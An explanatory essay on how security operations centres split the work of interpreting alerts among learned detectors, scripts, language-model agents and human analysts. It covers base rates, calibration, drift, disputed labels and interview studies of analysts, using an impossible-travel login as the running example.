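# Dividing interpretive responsibility between learned detectors and human analysts in security operations

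## What happens between an alert and a decision?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. No team can read everything that happens on a large network, so software checks the activity first and raises an alert when something may be an attack. Much of this software is made up of learned detectors, which flag activity using a model fitted to data instead of a rule that a person wrote. Before anyone locks an account or dismisses the alert, a person or another piece of software has to decide what the activity was, and somebody has to answer for that decision if it is wrong.

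Interpretive responsibility is both the job of deciding what an alert means and the duty to answer for that decision. When one analyst reads every alert and signs off every case, that person has both. Once detectors, scripts, outside contractors and language models take over parts of the work, the person who answers for a decision may not be the one who made it.

### People and tools

SOC analysts commonly work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Tier 1 analysts do triage, the first examination of an alert, and either close the alert or escalate it. Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders. Some organisations, especially small ones, buy some or all of this work from an outside provider.

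The process starts with the log, a running record that a computer or application keeps of what happens on it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. Adverse events are those with a negative consequence. An incident is a narrower category, roughly an actual or imminent breach of security, law or policy. Nelson and colleagues note that it often takes further analysis to tell whether an adverse event points to an incident.

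A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers logs from hundreds of machines into one place and, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), analyses them with rules, filters and a baseline of ordinary activity. A companion platform for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) runs playbooks, which are prepared sets of actions for particular kinds of event. Analysts track each case in a ticket. In Microsoft's Defender products, for example, the alert record has a status (new, in progress or resolved), an assigned user, a comment and a classification, which is initially "Not Set".

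### Kinds of detector

A signature is a hand-written description of a known bad pattern, such as a sequence of bytes from a piece of malware or a burst of failed logins from one machine. An analyst can read the signature and see why it raised an alert. A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled malicious or benign, and sorts new activity into the same categories.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, because it models normal activity and flags departures from it. Its alerts therefore indicate unusual activity, and plenty of unusual activity is harmless. A language-model agent usually starts after a detector raises an alert. It calls tools to look things up, reads the results and writes a report.

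Commercial products mix these methods. The "impossible travel" alert, for example, fires when one account is active in two distant places within an implausibly short time. The basic test is simple enough to write by hand, since it only compares a distance with a time. Vendors add a learned model to discard the many cases that have an ordinary explanation.

### From log entry to closed ticket

Suppose the logs show an accountant signing in from London at nine in the morning and from Singapore two hours later. The cities are about 10,900 kilometres apart, so one person would have had to travel at more than 5,000 kilometres an hour, about six times the speed of an airliner. Either someone else has the accountant's password, or the logged locations are misleading.

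Each login leaves an entry with the time, the account, the network address and details of the device. A network address is not a place, so the system looks up which country it probably belongs to. assafyatziv (2022), in *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel*, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, sets out how the company's detector went on from there:

1. The system gathers a user's activity in one country into a "visit", together with the browsers and internet providers that appeared during it.
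2. It leaves out addresses that do not correspond to a physical location. These include cloud providers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a server somewhere else.
3. It compares new activity with the visits stored over the last couple of days. If the two visits share enough properties, it raises no alert.
4. If the journey still looks impossible, it labels each visit normal or suspicious. The label rests partly on a learned profile of the user's usual locations, devices and activities, and partly on sign-in evidence such as a second authentication check or a registered device.
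5. Two normal visits cancel the alert. One suspicious visit is enough to raise it.

Whether the two logins become an alert also depends partly on a setting that an administrator may have chosen months earlier. According to Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies*, the detector spends seven days learning a new user's pattern, and a sensitivity slider then controls how much it suppresses. The high setting applies only the built-in suppressions, while the low setting also ignores activity that is common for that user or across the organisation. In June 2025 Microsoft began moving its anomaly policies to a model that adapts without manual configuration. Wherever that model replaces a local setting, the vendor makes the choice instead of the customer.

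If the alert fires, it joins the queue as a new ticket, and a tier 1 analyst picks it up. The alert can have several innocent causes. An employee's laptop at home may send some traffic directly and the rest through a company VPN in another country. A traveller's phone may switch between local Wi-Fi and a roaming connection routed through the home country. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* adds the case of a phone in airplane mode that stays connected to the company's mail service during the journey and sets off the alert when it reconnects on arrival.

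To tell these apart from a theft, the analyst has to look beyond the two logins. The same guide recommends comparing the device's operating system and browser with those of the user's known device, and checking the activity log for other risky behaviour, such as a large download from the new location. It also suggests asking the user's manager whether the user is travelling, or keeping a database of known travellers to check. A user's travel plans are an example of organisational context, which means facts about an organisation's people, machines, permissions and routines that bear on what an alert means.

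The analyst then reaches a verdict that the activity is benign, malicious or uncertain, and responds. If Singapore is an unlikely place for the accountant to be, Microsoft advises suspending the user, marking the account as compromised and resetting the password. If the accountant did fly there, the analyst dismisses the alert. If the Singapore address belongs to an approved VPN, the analyst dismisses the alert and also registers the address range, which changes what the detector will flag. The analyst enters a classification, adds a comment and marks the ticket resolved.

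### Names for the errors

A false positive is benign activity judged malicious. The SOC acts on one if it locks out an accountant who is on a business trip. A false negative is malicious activity judged benign or never flagged. One occurs if the SOC closes the ticket as travel while a thief reads the accountant's mail. Another occurs if a thief connects through a server in London, looks like the accountant at home and raises no alert.

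The base rate is the share of events of a given kind that are attacks. In this example, it is the share of such pairs of distant logins that involve a thief. Precision is the share of alerts caused by real attacks. It depends on both the detector and the base rate, so where attacks are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Precision also does not count attacks that raised no alert, so a detector can have high precision and still miss many attacks.

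Organisations count false positives differently. Microsoft uses an extra category, the benign true positive, for an alert on activity that was suspicious but not malicious, such as an authorised test of the company's defences. In its guide, Microsoft classifies a confirmed business trip as a false positive when the alert is for impossible travel, but as a benign true positive when the alert is for activity from an infrequent country. A manager who counts only tickets marked "false positive" would therefore count the same harmless trip against the first detector but not the second. Some alerts never receive a verdict, and Ndichu and colleagues define a separate "uninvestigated rate" for the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision.

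### Five steps in one phrase

People say that a SOC "handled" an alert, and the phrase runs together five things that different parties can do.

| Step | In the impossible-travel case | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Singling out the two logins | A vendor's detector, as a local administrator has tuned it |
| Gathering evidence | Checking devices, VPN addresses and travel plans | A tier 1 analyst or a language-model agent |
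| Reaching a verdict | Deciding whether the login was the accountant's | An analyst, an outside provider, an agent or a script |
| Choosing a response | Suspending the account or leaving it alone | An analyst, a manager or a playbook |
| Answering for the outcome | Explaining and putting right a lockout or a theft | The organisation, a named manager or a provider under contract |

Several of these divisions already exist in products. In Microsoft's training module for its Security Copilot assistant, the language model supplies context on an impossible-travel alert, and an administrator decides whether the threat is real. Dropzone AI, which sells an investigating agent, describes a case in which the agent resolved an atypical-travel alert as a false positive without an analyst. The agent first traced the IP addresses behind the alert to a mobile carrier, checked 30 days of the user's IP address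 history and found meetings in Denver in the user's calendar. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is evidence that the division is possible but little evidence of how well it works.

Software far simpler than an agent can also close an alert. In an example from Microsoft, a scripted flow marks an alert as legitimate travel and resolves it if the user has an out-of-office message turned on and nobody has tagged the user as high risk. No one examines the particular login, because whoever wrote the conditions has already decided every case that meets them. The conditions are also weak evidence, since the first would still be met if a thief logged in with the stolen password of someone on holiday.

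An alert can trigger a response without an analyst's verdict. Microsoft explains that customers of Defender for Cloud Apps can set actions to run automatically on alerts from an anomaly policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may treat regular behaviour as an incident and isolate it, disrupting services. It says organisations that automate responses may need legal counsel or risk and compliance experts as well as security staff.

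Choosing a response takes different knowledge from reaching a verdict, even when one analyst does both. An uncertain verdict on the accountant's login might justify a forced password reset, which takes the accountant a few minutes. The same verdict on an account that runs a factory's control software might warrant a phone call first, because suspending that account could stop production.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that security teams need the authority to ask users about their behaviour, and that in-house staff may understand the network better than an outside provider does. A provider that decides what an alert means but cannot question the user involved lacks one of the most useful pieces of evidence.

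### A task and a duty

Anything that can produce a verdict on an alert can interpret it, well or badly. Only a person or an organisation that others can hold to account can answer for the verdict, which means explaining it when asked, correcting it and bearing the consequences if it is wrong. An organisation can quickly hand interpretation to a script, but that does not settle who answers for the script's verdicts.

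The official guidance comes closest to this distinction in the planning questions that the Australian Cyber Security Centre poses for a new platform. These include which teams are responsible for the implementation, including maintenance, and who will be accountable for it. The Centre also calls for an accountable "System Owner". But all of this concerns the platform, and an organisation could answer every question without deciding who is accountable for a wrongly closed ticket. It is easy to leave this undecided because, as Nelson and colleagues observe, many individuals, teams and third parties share the roles in incident response.

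If a thief had made the logins in the accountant's case and the out-of-office script had closed the ticket, the vendor's detector would have flagged the logins correctly, but the tier 1 analyst on shift would never have seen the alert. The script, which an engineer wrote and a manager approved to save analysts' time, would have interpreted the alert. Each of the people involved could then point to someone else when the accountant's employer asked what went wrong.

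The duty can also fall on someone who did little of the task. Microsoft's identity service keeps a history that shows which administrator confirmed that an account was compromised, and it records a user's own report of a suspicious login prompt as a separate signal. This kind of history shows who entered a verdict but not who worked it out. If a busy analyst reads only the last line of an agent's persuasive report on the Singapore login and clicks "resolved", the ticket records the analyst's name even though the agent did the investigation.

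## What can a learned detector establish on its own?

A learned detector usually outputs a number, and software raises an alert when that number crosses a threshold. For the accountant's two logins, the output reflected how far the Singapore login departed from the accountant's history. The analyst still has to determine whether a thief made that login.

### What the score measures

A supervised classifier gives a high score to a new event that has much in common with events people labelled as attacks, whereas an anomaly detector gives a high score to activity that differs greatly from past behaviour.

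In *Bridging the Closed-World Gap*, Pentapalli, Riep and colleagues (2026) combined a classifier and an anomaly component in one detector, which reads the requests that programs make to an operating system. The classifier compares nine features of each request, such as the process name and the number of arguments, with suspicious insider activity in its training data. The anomaly component groups benign requests into clusters and measures the straight-line distance from each new request to the centre of the nearest cluster. The detector rescales this distance and outputs either the result or the classifier's score, whichever is larger.

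A learned detector can measure how closely activity resembles known attacks or how far it departs from the usual pattern, but neither measurement establishes intent, authorisation or harm. An administrator who copies a customer database at midnight for an approved migration may resemble a data thief and depart sharply from the usual pattern. A thief who reads a few messages a day in a stolen mailbox may not resemble a known attack or depart much from normal use.

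Classifiers have particular trouble with events unlike anything in their training data. A standard classifier assigns every event to one of its known categories, even if the event is of a wholly new kind. Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, show that a common way of turning scores into probabilities can give a nearly 100% probability that an event belongs to a known category, even when it is far from any training example. They tested an alternative whose probabilities fall towards zero with distance from the known data, which lets it label an event "unknown". On a dataset from 1999, which they consider too old to represent modern networks, the standard classifier did slightly better when attack types absent from training counted for less than about 7% of the accuracy score, and the alternative did better above that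 weight. A person still has to find out what an event labelled "unknown" was.

### What detectors do better than people

The clearest advantage of a learned detector is that it can inspect far more events than analysts can. If one day's logs contain a million records, an analyst reading one per second would need more than 11 days without a break to read them. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran learned rules on network traffic at 7.8 gigabits per second, with a median delay of 3.1 microseconds per packet. No team of analysts could inspect traffic at that rate, so without automated inspection, most events would not be inspected at all.

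A fixed model also gives the same record the same score every time, so a SOC can sort a day's events by score and start with the highest. Researchers often measure ranking quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign event. The detector built by Pentapalli and colleagues reached 0.995 on its test data. A detector can rank events this well even when its scores are poor estimates of probability.

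Software can also connect records that look harmless individually. A document may start a script, the script may write a file, and the file may open a connection to an unfamiliar address. Provenance-based detectors represent processes, files and network connections as points in a graph, draw lines to show how they interacted, and look for unusual interactions. An analyst can reconstruct such a chain for one case, but not for every process on every machine.

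### Twenty attacks in a million events

Even a detector that does all this well can produce mostly false alerts. Axelsson explained why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small site with a few dozen computers. He assumed that each day the site generates 1,000,000 audit records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in 10 records, which gives a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000.

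Suppose a detector examines 20 attack records and 999,980 benign ones, and flags 99% of the attack records and 0.1% of the benign ones. It produces about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Its precision is therefore 20 out of 1,020, or about 2%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Precision reaches 50% when false alerts equal true alerts in number. To reach that precision with 20 true alerts a day, the detector can raise only about 20 false alerts on 999,980 benign records, a false-positive rate of about 2 in 100,000. That is one-fiftieth of the rate in the first calculation.

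| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raising the detection rate from 70% to 99% increases precision only from 1.4% to 1.9%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance. He compared published results with his requirement and found that several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The anomaly detectors did worst, while some signature-based detectors came close to meeting the requirement.

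An alert is still strong evidence. Before the alert, the odds that a given record belonged to an attack were about 1 to 50,000. The detector is 990 times as likely to flag an attack record as a benign one, so the alert raises the odds to about 1 to 50. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the record, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, the odds would rise to about 20 to 1. But two detectors that read the same log tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement usually raises the odds by much less.

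The absence of an alert is also easy to misread. Almost all records are benign to begin with, so more than 99.99% of unflagged records are benign whether the detector catches 99% of attacks or only 10%. A high share of benign records among the unflagged ones therefore doesn't show that the detector catches attacks.

Axelsson's figures are assumptions, and he described his probabilities as subjective. The number of false alerts also depends on the unit of counting. If software bundles every 10 records into one event, the same site has 100,000 events and two attacks a day. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the analyst then gets about 100 false alerts a day instead of 1,000, though precision stays near 2%. Axelsson also acknowledged that an intruder who poses as a legitimate user might leave traces in far more than 10 records, which would give an anomaly detector more evidence.

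An organisation can also change the base rate by asking a narrower question. Among all log records, attacks are extremely rare, but among pairs of logins from distant countries they may be much more common. If one such pair in 100 involved a thief, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of about 91%. It might not keep those error rates, because the remaining benign cases are the ones that look most like theft. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes changing the response instead of the detector, using policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

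### Sommer and Paxson's argument

The rarity of attacks is only one difficulty for learned detectors. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why few organisations relied on machine learning to detect intrusions when it had succeeded at tasks such as recommending products and filtering spam. They argued that finding attacks is a different and harder task, and gave six reasons. Learned detectors have since become standard in commercial products, but some of their reasons have held up better than others.

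Machine learning is best at finding events similar to its training data, but defenders also want to find attacks unlike any seen before. Methods that recognise unfamiliar events have eased this problem. Pentapalli and colleagues tested their detector on a kind of attack that was absent from its training data, and it caught 99.3% of the malicious events. It also flagged 15.3% of the benign ones, which they attribute to a change in the data between training and testing. They expect that a different threshold would sharply reduce these false alarms. Without that adjustment, only about one alert in 7,700 would be correct at Axelsson's base rate.

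Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that a shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, whereas a false alert uses up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Better models reduce the number of errors but not the harm each one does. Faster investigation would reduce the time lost to each false alert, though it wouldn't limit the damage from a missed attack.

Normal network traffic also varies so much that it is hard to define. Fu and colleagues have made real progress on this problem by learning a separate description of benign traffic for each server, on the grounds that traffic to one server is fairly stable. Their detector reached an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of attacks detected) of 97.6% after one day of benign traffic from a standard test set, and 99.7% after five days. The test data came from a network of 25 users, so the result does not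 show how well the method would work in a large company.

They also complained that detectors were hard to evaluate, because organisations rarely share real traffic and the public datasets were old and artificial. Researchers now have more and newer datasets, but disputes over the labels can still change a detector's reported precision from excellent to almost zero. Attackers can also adapt to a detector or gradually teach it that their activity is normal. This problem remains open, and Fu and colleagues leave attackers who probe or imitate the learned rules to future work.

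The remaining difficulty, which Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap, matters most for dividing responsibility. It is the gap between a detection result and what that result means to the people who run the network. A detector can correctly flag activity as abnormal, but the operator still has to work out what the abnormality means. The answer depends partly on local policy. The same file-sharing traffic may be ordinary at a university and a serious breach at a bank.

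Sommer and Paxson recommended giving each learned detector a narrow task and understanding why it works. The impossible-travel detector follows that advice because its alert comes with a specific hypothesis, that two people are using one account, so the analyst knows what to check. A general anomaly score of 0.97 comes with no such hypothesis. A narrow task leaves less for the analyst to interpret, but someone still has to find out whether the accountant flew to Singapore.

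In malware research, Smith, Carbajal and colleagues (2020) also use the phrase, in *Mind the Gap*, for the difference between the features that models commonly use, such as patterns in a program's code, and what the program does when it runs. They argue that a model cannot learn behaviour from features that do not describe it.

### Records that no model can tell apart

A small example shows the limit that Smith and colleagues describe. Suppose 100 login records are identical in every field that a detector reads, and that permitted users made 97 of them and intruders made three. The detector's score depends only on those fields, so all 100 records get the same score. Flagging them all catches the three intruder logins but raises 97 false alerts, while flagging none misses all three. Flagging half at random would, on average, catch 1.5 of the intruder logins and raise 48.5 false alerts, so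 precision would still be 3%.

The best possible detector would give each record a 3% probability of being an attack. A bigger model or more training examples could make that estimate more accurate but could not identify the three intruders. Smith and colleagues make the general point that error is irreducible when a model's data lacks the information needed to answer the question. Separating the intruders from the permitted users requires a further fact that differs between them.

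Legitimate and malicious software can use the same techniques. *A Survey of Stealth Malware Attacks* (Rudd, Rozsa and colleagues, 2016) discusses hooking, which diverts a running program into other code. Malware uses it to hide files, but software makers use it to repair programs without restarting them, and some security products use it too. Hooking is fairly easy to detect, but telling the legitimate uses from the malicious ones is hard.

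Giving the detector more data can reduce the overlap between the records of permitted users and intruders, because that overlap depends on which fields the detector reads. Suppose it can also read the company's travel bookings, and 95 of the 97 permitted users have a trip booked while none of the three intruders do. The detector can now clear those 95 records. Three of the remaining five belong to intruders, so precision rises from 3% to 60%.

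In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited provenance-based detectors and found a programming defect in one of them. The detector was supposed to read only fixed attributes, such as whether an item was a process, a file or a network connection, but the defect also gave it information that depended on how many connections each item had. When they corrected the defect in a version limited to item types, its ranking got worse in every paired comparison on two machines, so the extra information had been helping.

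More data helps only if software can read the relevant fact when it scores the event and an attacker cannot copy or exploit that fact. Software cannot read a manager's spoken permission, and a thief who reads the accountant's mail can wait for a booked trip and log in from the destination country. Some attackers are authorized users. When an employee with every necessary permission downloads client files to sell them, the device, location and access rights may all match those of an honest colleague doing the same job. The difference is the employee's purpose, which no log records directly. Later events may reveal it, but by then the employee may have sold the files.

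### When 0.9 does not mean 90%

A detector's scores are calibrated if each score equals the fraction of events receiving it that are attacks, so that 90% of events scored 0.9 are attacks. Scores may not be calibrated even when the data separates attacks from benign activity.

Distances are not probabilities. Pentapalli and colleagues convert theirs with an S-shaped curve whose midpoint is the median distance of benign events in a validation set, so a benign event at the median receives a "probability" of 0.5. The conversion puts distances on the same scale as the classifier's output but does not make them chances of an attack. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) shows the practical effect. When the researchers ranked alerts by scores from Isolation Forest, a common anomaly detector, the ranking collapsed even after they rescaled the scores.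 A method that also considered each alert's severity remained stable.

Another obstacle is that the right probability depends on the base rate, which varies from place to place. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) therefore proposes calibrating to the false-positive rate, which depends only on benign events. In this scheme, a score of 0.5 always means that one benign event in 1,000 would score at least as high, and a score of 0.7 means one in 10,000. Berlin, who works for the security vendor Cisco, designed the scheme because retraining changes a model's raw scores, which disrupts any system that relies on a fixed threshold.

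He tested it on credit-card fraud instead of computer attacks. Fraud made up 0.172% of the transactions, and the detector caught 83% of it at a threshold of 0.5. Those figures imply that about 59% of flagged transactions were fraudulent. At Axelsson's base rate of 20 in a million, the same detection rate and threshold would give a precision of 1.6%. The score would still correspond to the same false-positive rate, but an analyst who read 0.5 as an even chance of an attack would be badly wrong at this lower base rate.

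Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. Berlin's rule of thumb is that estimating a rate *p* to within a relative error *r* takes about 4/(*r*²*p*) benign samples. Checking a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 50% therefore takes about 1.6 million samples. Axelsson's site needs a rate of 2 in 100,000 to reach 50% precision. Checking that rate to within the same relative error would take about 800,000 samples, or most of a day's records, and someone would have to be sure that all of them were benign.

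A learned detector can be well calibrated on a given test set. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.041 for a system that analyzes traffic from connected devices in several stages, so its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about four percentage points on average. Its mean confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.73 when it was wrong, so confidence helped separate correct results from errors but was still fairly high for the errors. These figures could change with a different mix of traffic.

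### When behaviour changes

Detectors learn from past data, which matches current behavior less well as people change jobs, install software and move offices. Specialists call this mismatch drift. It can undo a detector's calibration before its accuracy visibly drops.

Conformal prediction is a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of one. If new data resembles the calibration data, the set contains the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), researchers calibrated language models on one collection of network traffic and tested them on another. Two of the models still gave the correct label as their first choice in 77–78% of cases, but almost all the prediction sets were empty, and the share that contained the correct label fell to zero. A SOC could notice this problem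 without knowing the correct labels, because empty sets should be rare under normal conditions.

Statistical corrections for drift do not cover every change an attacker can cause. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) tested a standard correction that gives more weight to calibration examples resembling the new data. This correction did not restore the promised reliability when an attacker manipulated features of the traffic. Calibrating on examples altered in the same way did restore it, but the defender has to anticipate the manipulation to do this.

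Thresholds can be fragile even without drift. Some provenance-based detectors raise an alert whenever a score exceeds the highest score in a validation set of benign activity. Moon and colleagues note that if the validation set has *N* items and nothing else changes, a new benign item's score exceeds that maximum with probability 1/(*N* + 1). The size of the validation set therefore determines the false-alarm rate, even if no one chose that rate. When they reduced the validation data for one trained model, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

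### When the labels are in doubt

Measuring precision or calibration depends on knowing which events were attacks. Moon and colleagues show how much this can matter, using the output of a detector called ThreaTrace on a public recording of activity on one computer. The detector had raised 994 alarms, with a reported precision of 0.938. Only seven of those alarms were on items labelled as part of an attack, which gives a precision of 0.007.

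The higher figure came from a scoring rule that credits detections and discards false positives within two connections of a labelled item. This rule gave a count of 12,847 correct out of 13,690, far more than the number of alarms, so the figure does not mean that 94 of every 100 alerts were correct.

The same output from another detector, MAGIC, scored 0.944 or below 0.001, depending on which of two published label sets Moon and colleagues used. One set marks 12,852 items as attack-related and the other marks 46, so even the base rate is in dispute, by a factor of about 280. The researchers do not claim to know which set is right. They also found that four of the nine detectors they audited used the test labels to choose a model or a threshold, which makes results look better than they would on new data. When they removed this advantage from four configurations, a 0-to-1 summary measure of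 ranking quality fell by 0.16 to 0.33.

Correctly labelled samples can also be unrepresentative. According to Smith and colleagues, dataset builders often select samples that several signature-based tools agree on. A classifier trained on those samples learns to reproduce the older tools' labels on the easiest cases, and a test on similar samples measures how well it does so.

In a SOC, analysts' verdicts can become a detector's training labels. Fu and colleagues' system retrains on alerts that operators have confirmed as false positives, and by design it keeps accepting traffic it has accepted before. If an operator wrongly dismisses an attack, the system may learn to let similar traffic through until someone edits the rule. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on trusted operators.

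### Detectors that give their reasons

Many detectors come with a separate program that explains their alerts, but its explanations are approximations and may not match how the detector works. Fu and colleagues designed IDSForge to avoid this problem by using the same rules to detect and to explain.

IDSForge learns from benign traffic only. It turns each example into a rule that sets a range for each relevant feature. One rule might accept connections with an average packet length of 430 to 610 bytes and between 9 and 22 packets sent to the server. The system then merges overlapping rules and loads them into an ordinary network-monitoring engine. It raises an alert when a connection fits no rule for its server, and explains the alert by showing the nearest rule and the conditions the connection broke.

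To compare this with separate explanation programs, Fu and colleagues trained a conventional anomaly detector, applied four such programs to it on three datasets, and measured how often each program's decisions matched the detector's. Two widely used programs, LIME and LEMNA, matched it on only 13–17% of connections when the researchers combined each program's individual explanations into a general model. A third matched it on 47–60%, and the best on 93–95%. IDSForge scores 100% by definition, because its explanation is the detector. An analyst using it therefore sees the true cause of an alert, although the alert itself may still be wrong.

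IDSForge was accurate as well, with F1 scores of at least 98.8% on six datasets, but half of the connections in each test set were malicious. In the comparison of explanations, which covered three of the datasets, it wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.5% of benign connections. If only 20 in a million connections were malicious, those error rates would mean that only 0.4% to 2% of its alerts were correct. The explanations for the false alerts would be just as faithful as those for the true ones.

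The reason a detector flags an event is not necessarily evidence of an attack. If it flags a connection because the average packet length exceeded 860 bytes, that supports the idea of an attack only if attacks exceed that length more often than benign connections do. How strongly it supports the idea depends on how much more often they do. A detector trained only on benign traffic has no information about how attacks behave. It can establish that the connection differed from earlier traffic to that server, and in what way.

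A classifier's reasons bear more directly on the question because it has learned from examples of the activity it is meant to find. The classifier in Pentapalli and colleagues' system uses rules that a person can read. With only its top 10 rules, it caught all 786 suspicious events in the validation data but also flagged more than 6,000 benign ones, for a precision of 11%. The full set of rules made the explanation longer and raised precision to 46%, which means more than half of the flagged events were still benign.

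Faithful reasons are still useful because analysts can use them to decide what to check. If a detector flags a connection for breaking a condition on packet length, and the server's owners added a page of large downloads that morning, the analyst can check whether the connection went to that page. If it did not, the innocent explanation is weaker, which the analyst could not have learned from the score alone.

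## What do analysts add, and how often are they right?

Analysts can tell apart logins that look identical to a detector by using organisational context that it never received. This context is evidence because it makes one explanation of an alert more likely than another. It helps only if analysts find it and interpret it correctly, and few researchers have tested whether they do.

### Facts from inside the organisation

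In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners online and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, for about an hour each, to learn how analysts decide whether an alert is real. Five of the SOCs sold monitoring to other organisations, and most belonged to security companies. The researchers recruited participants through their own institutional contacts. Such interviews show how analysts explain their judgements, but not how often those judgements are right.

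Some of the facts that interviewees relied on were about who owned what, and others were about what someone had authorised. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company. An analyst described a flood of network test messages that came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks could not explain the traffic either.

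Analysts also need to know what is routine for each customer. One had learned to check a customer's working week, because in some countries offices close on Fridays and their networks go silent. Another had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes a table from a database, and attackers try to slip such commands into websites, so every sale set off an alert. The analyst could not switch off the detection signature, because a real attack might use the same words.

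The harm an interruption would cause affects the response to an alert more than the verdict on it. One analyst said security teams put availability first because outages bring fines. Outside providers often have no authority to shut anything down, so they notify the customer, who decides what to do. However, interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues that providers' analysts pass on many doubtful alerts because they fear missing a real one. The customer then has to do some of the interpretation it paid the provider to do.

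Providers also see only the logs that a customer agrees to share. Some government customers classify their network diagrams, so an analyst without the right clearance may never see the layout of the network under attack.

### What "99% false positives" refers to

The figure in the title is an unmeasured estimate from one lead analyst, who said in conversation that 99% of the alarms his or her SOC generated were false positives. In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. The estimates some of them gave varied widely. One said that one in every 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

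When the researchers asked what "false positive" meant, interviewees distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. A false alarm is an alert with no security-related event behind it, which is a fault in the tool. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, much like Microsoft's "benign true positive". One interviewee gave the example of a signature that detects outdated versions of Java. It works as intended, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so it produces many alerts that nobody acts on. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

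An engineer can fix a false alarm by improving the detector, but a benign trigger is harmless only because of a decision the organisation has made, which someone has to know about. The old Java version is still a weakness, so an analyst who closes the alert is relying on a manager's decision to accept the risk. If no manager has made that decision, the analyst makes it by closing the alert.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues had earlier found what seems to be the opposite in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019). Of the eight analysts and ten managers they interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major problem. Their teams corrected noisy rules as they found them. One manager said it was possible to eliminate false positives entirely, but only by missing some real attacks.

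The most common complaint was poor visibility of the organisation's devices and network, which 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers raised. One interviewee at a university could not keep a list of machines because each student was expected to bring at least four devices. The team there traced the people who had logged in instead of the machines they used.

The two studies' main findings conflict less than they appear to. People who see most unwanted alerts as benign triggers may not blame the detector for them, and a team that cannot find out who owns a device will struggle to recognise a benign trigger. Both studies describe a lack of context. Neither study checked the interviewees' impressions against alert records.

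### Counting alerts at a supercomputing centre

Such records are hard to obtain, but Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained those of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. They analysed 115 million alerts from one network-monitoring tool between 2018 and 2022, and read the SOC's reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, 11 of which occurred during the alert period. The nine-member SOC received about 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day.

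The researchers worked through the types of alert with two of the SOC's analysts and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

These shares appear to cover only the later part of the data, from December 2020 onwards. Yang and colleagues counted 7.06 million benign triggers, which is 48.91% of about 14.4 million alerts, and the SOC received roughly that many alerts in this period.

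The table partly supports the lead analyst's 99% figure, but the tool's precision depends heavily on which attacks count as real. It was 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Both figures are correct, so a manager comparing two detectors would need to know which definition each vendor had used.

Almost a quarter of the alerts had no known cause, even with two insiders helping. The largest group of benign triggers came from external penetration tests, in which authorized testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. The SOC had not documented all of its benign triggers well, so the researchers needed considerable manual work to identify them. Analysts can't use context that only an off-duty colleague remembers, and the SOC did tend to discover attacks during its analysts' working hours.

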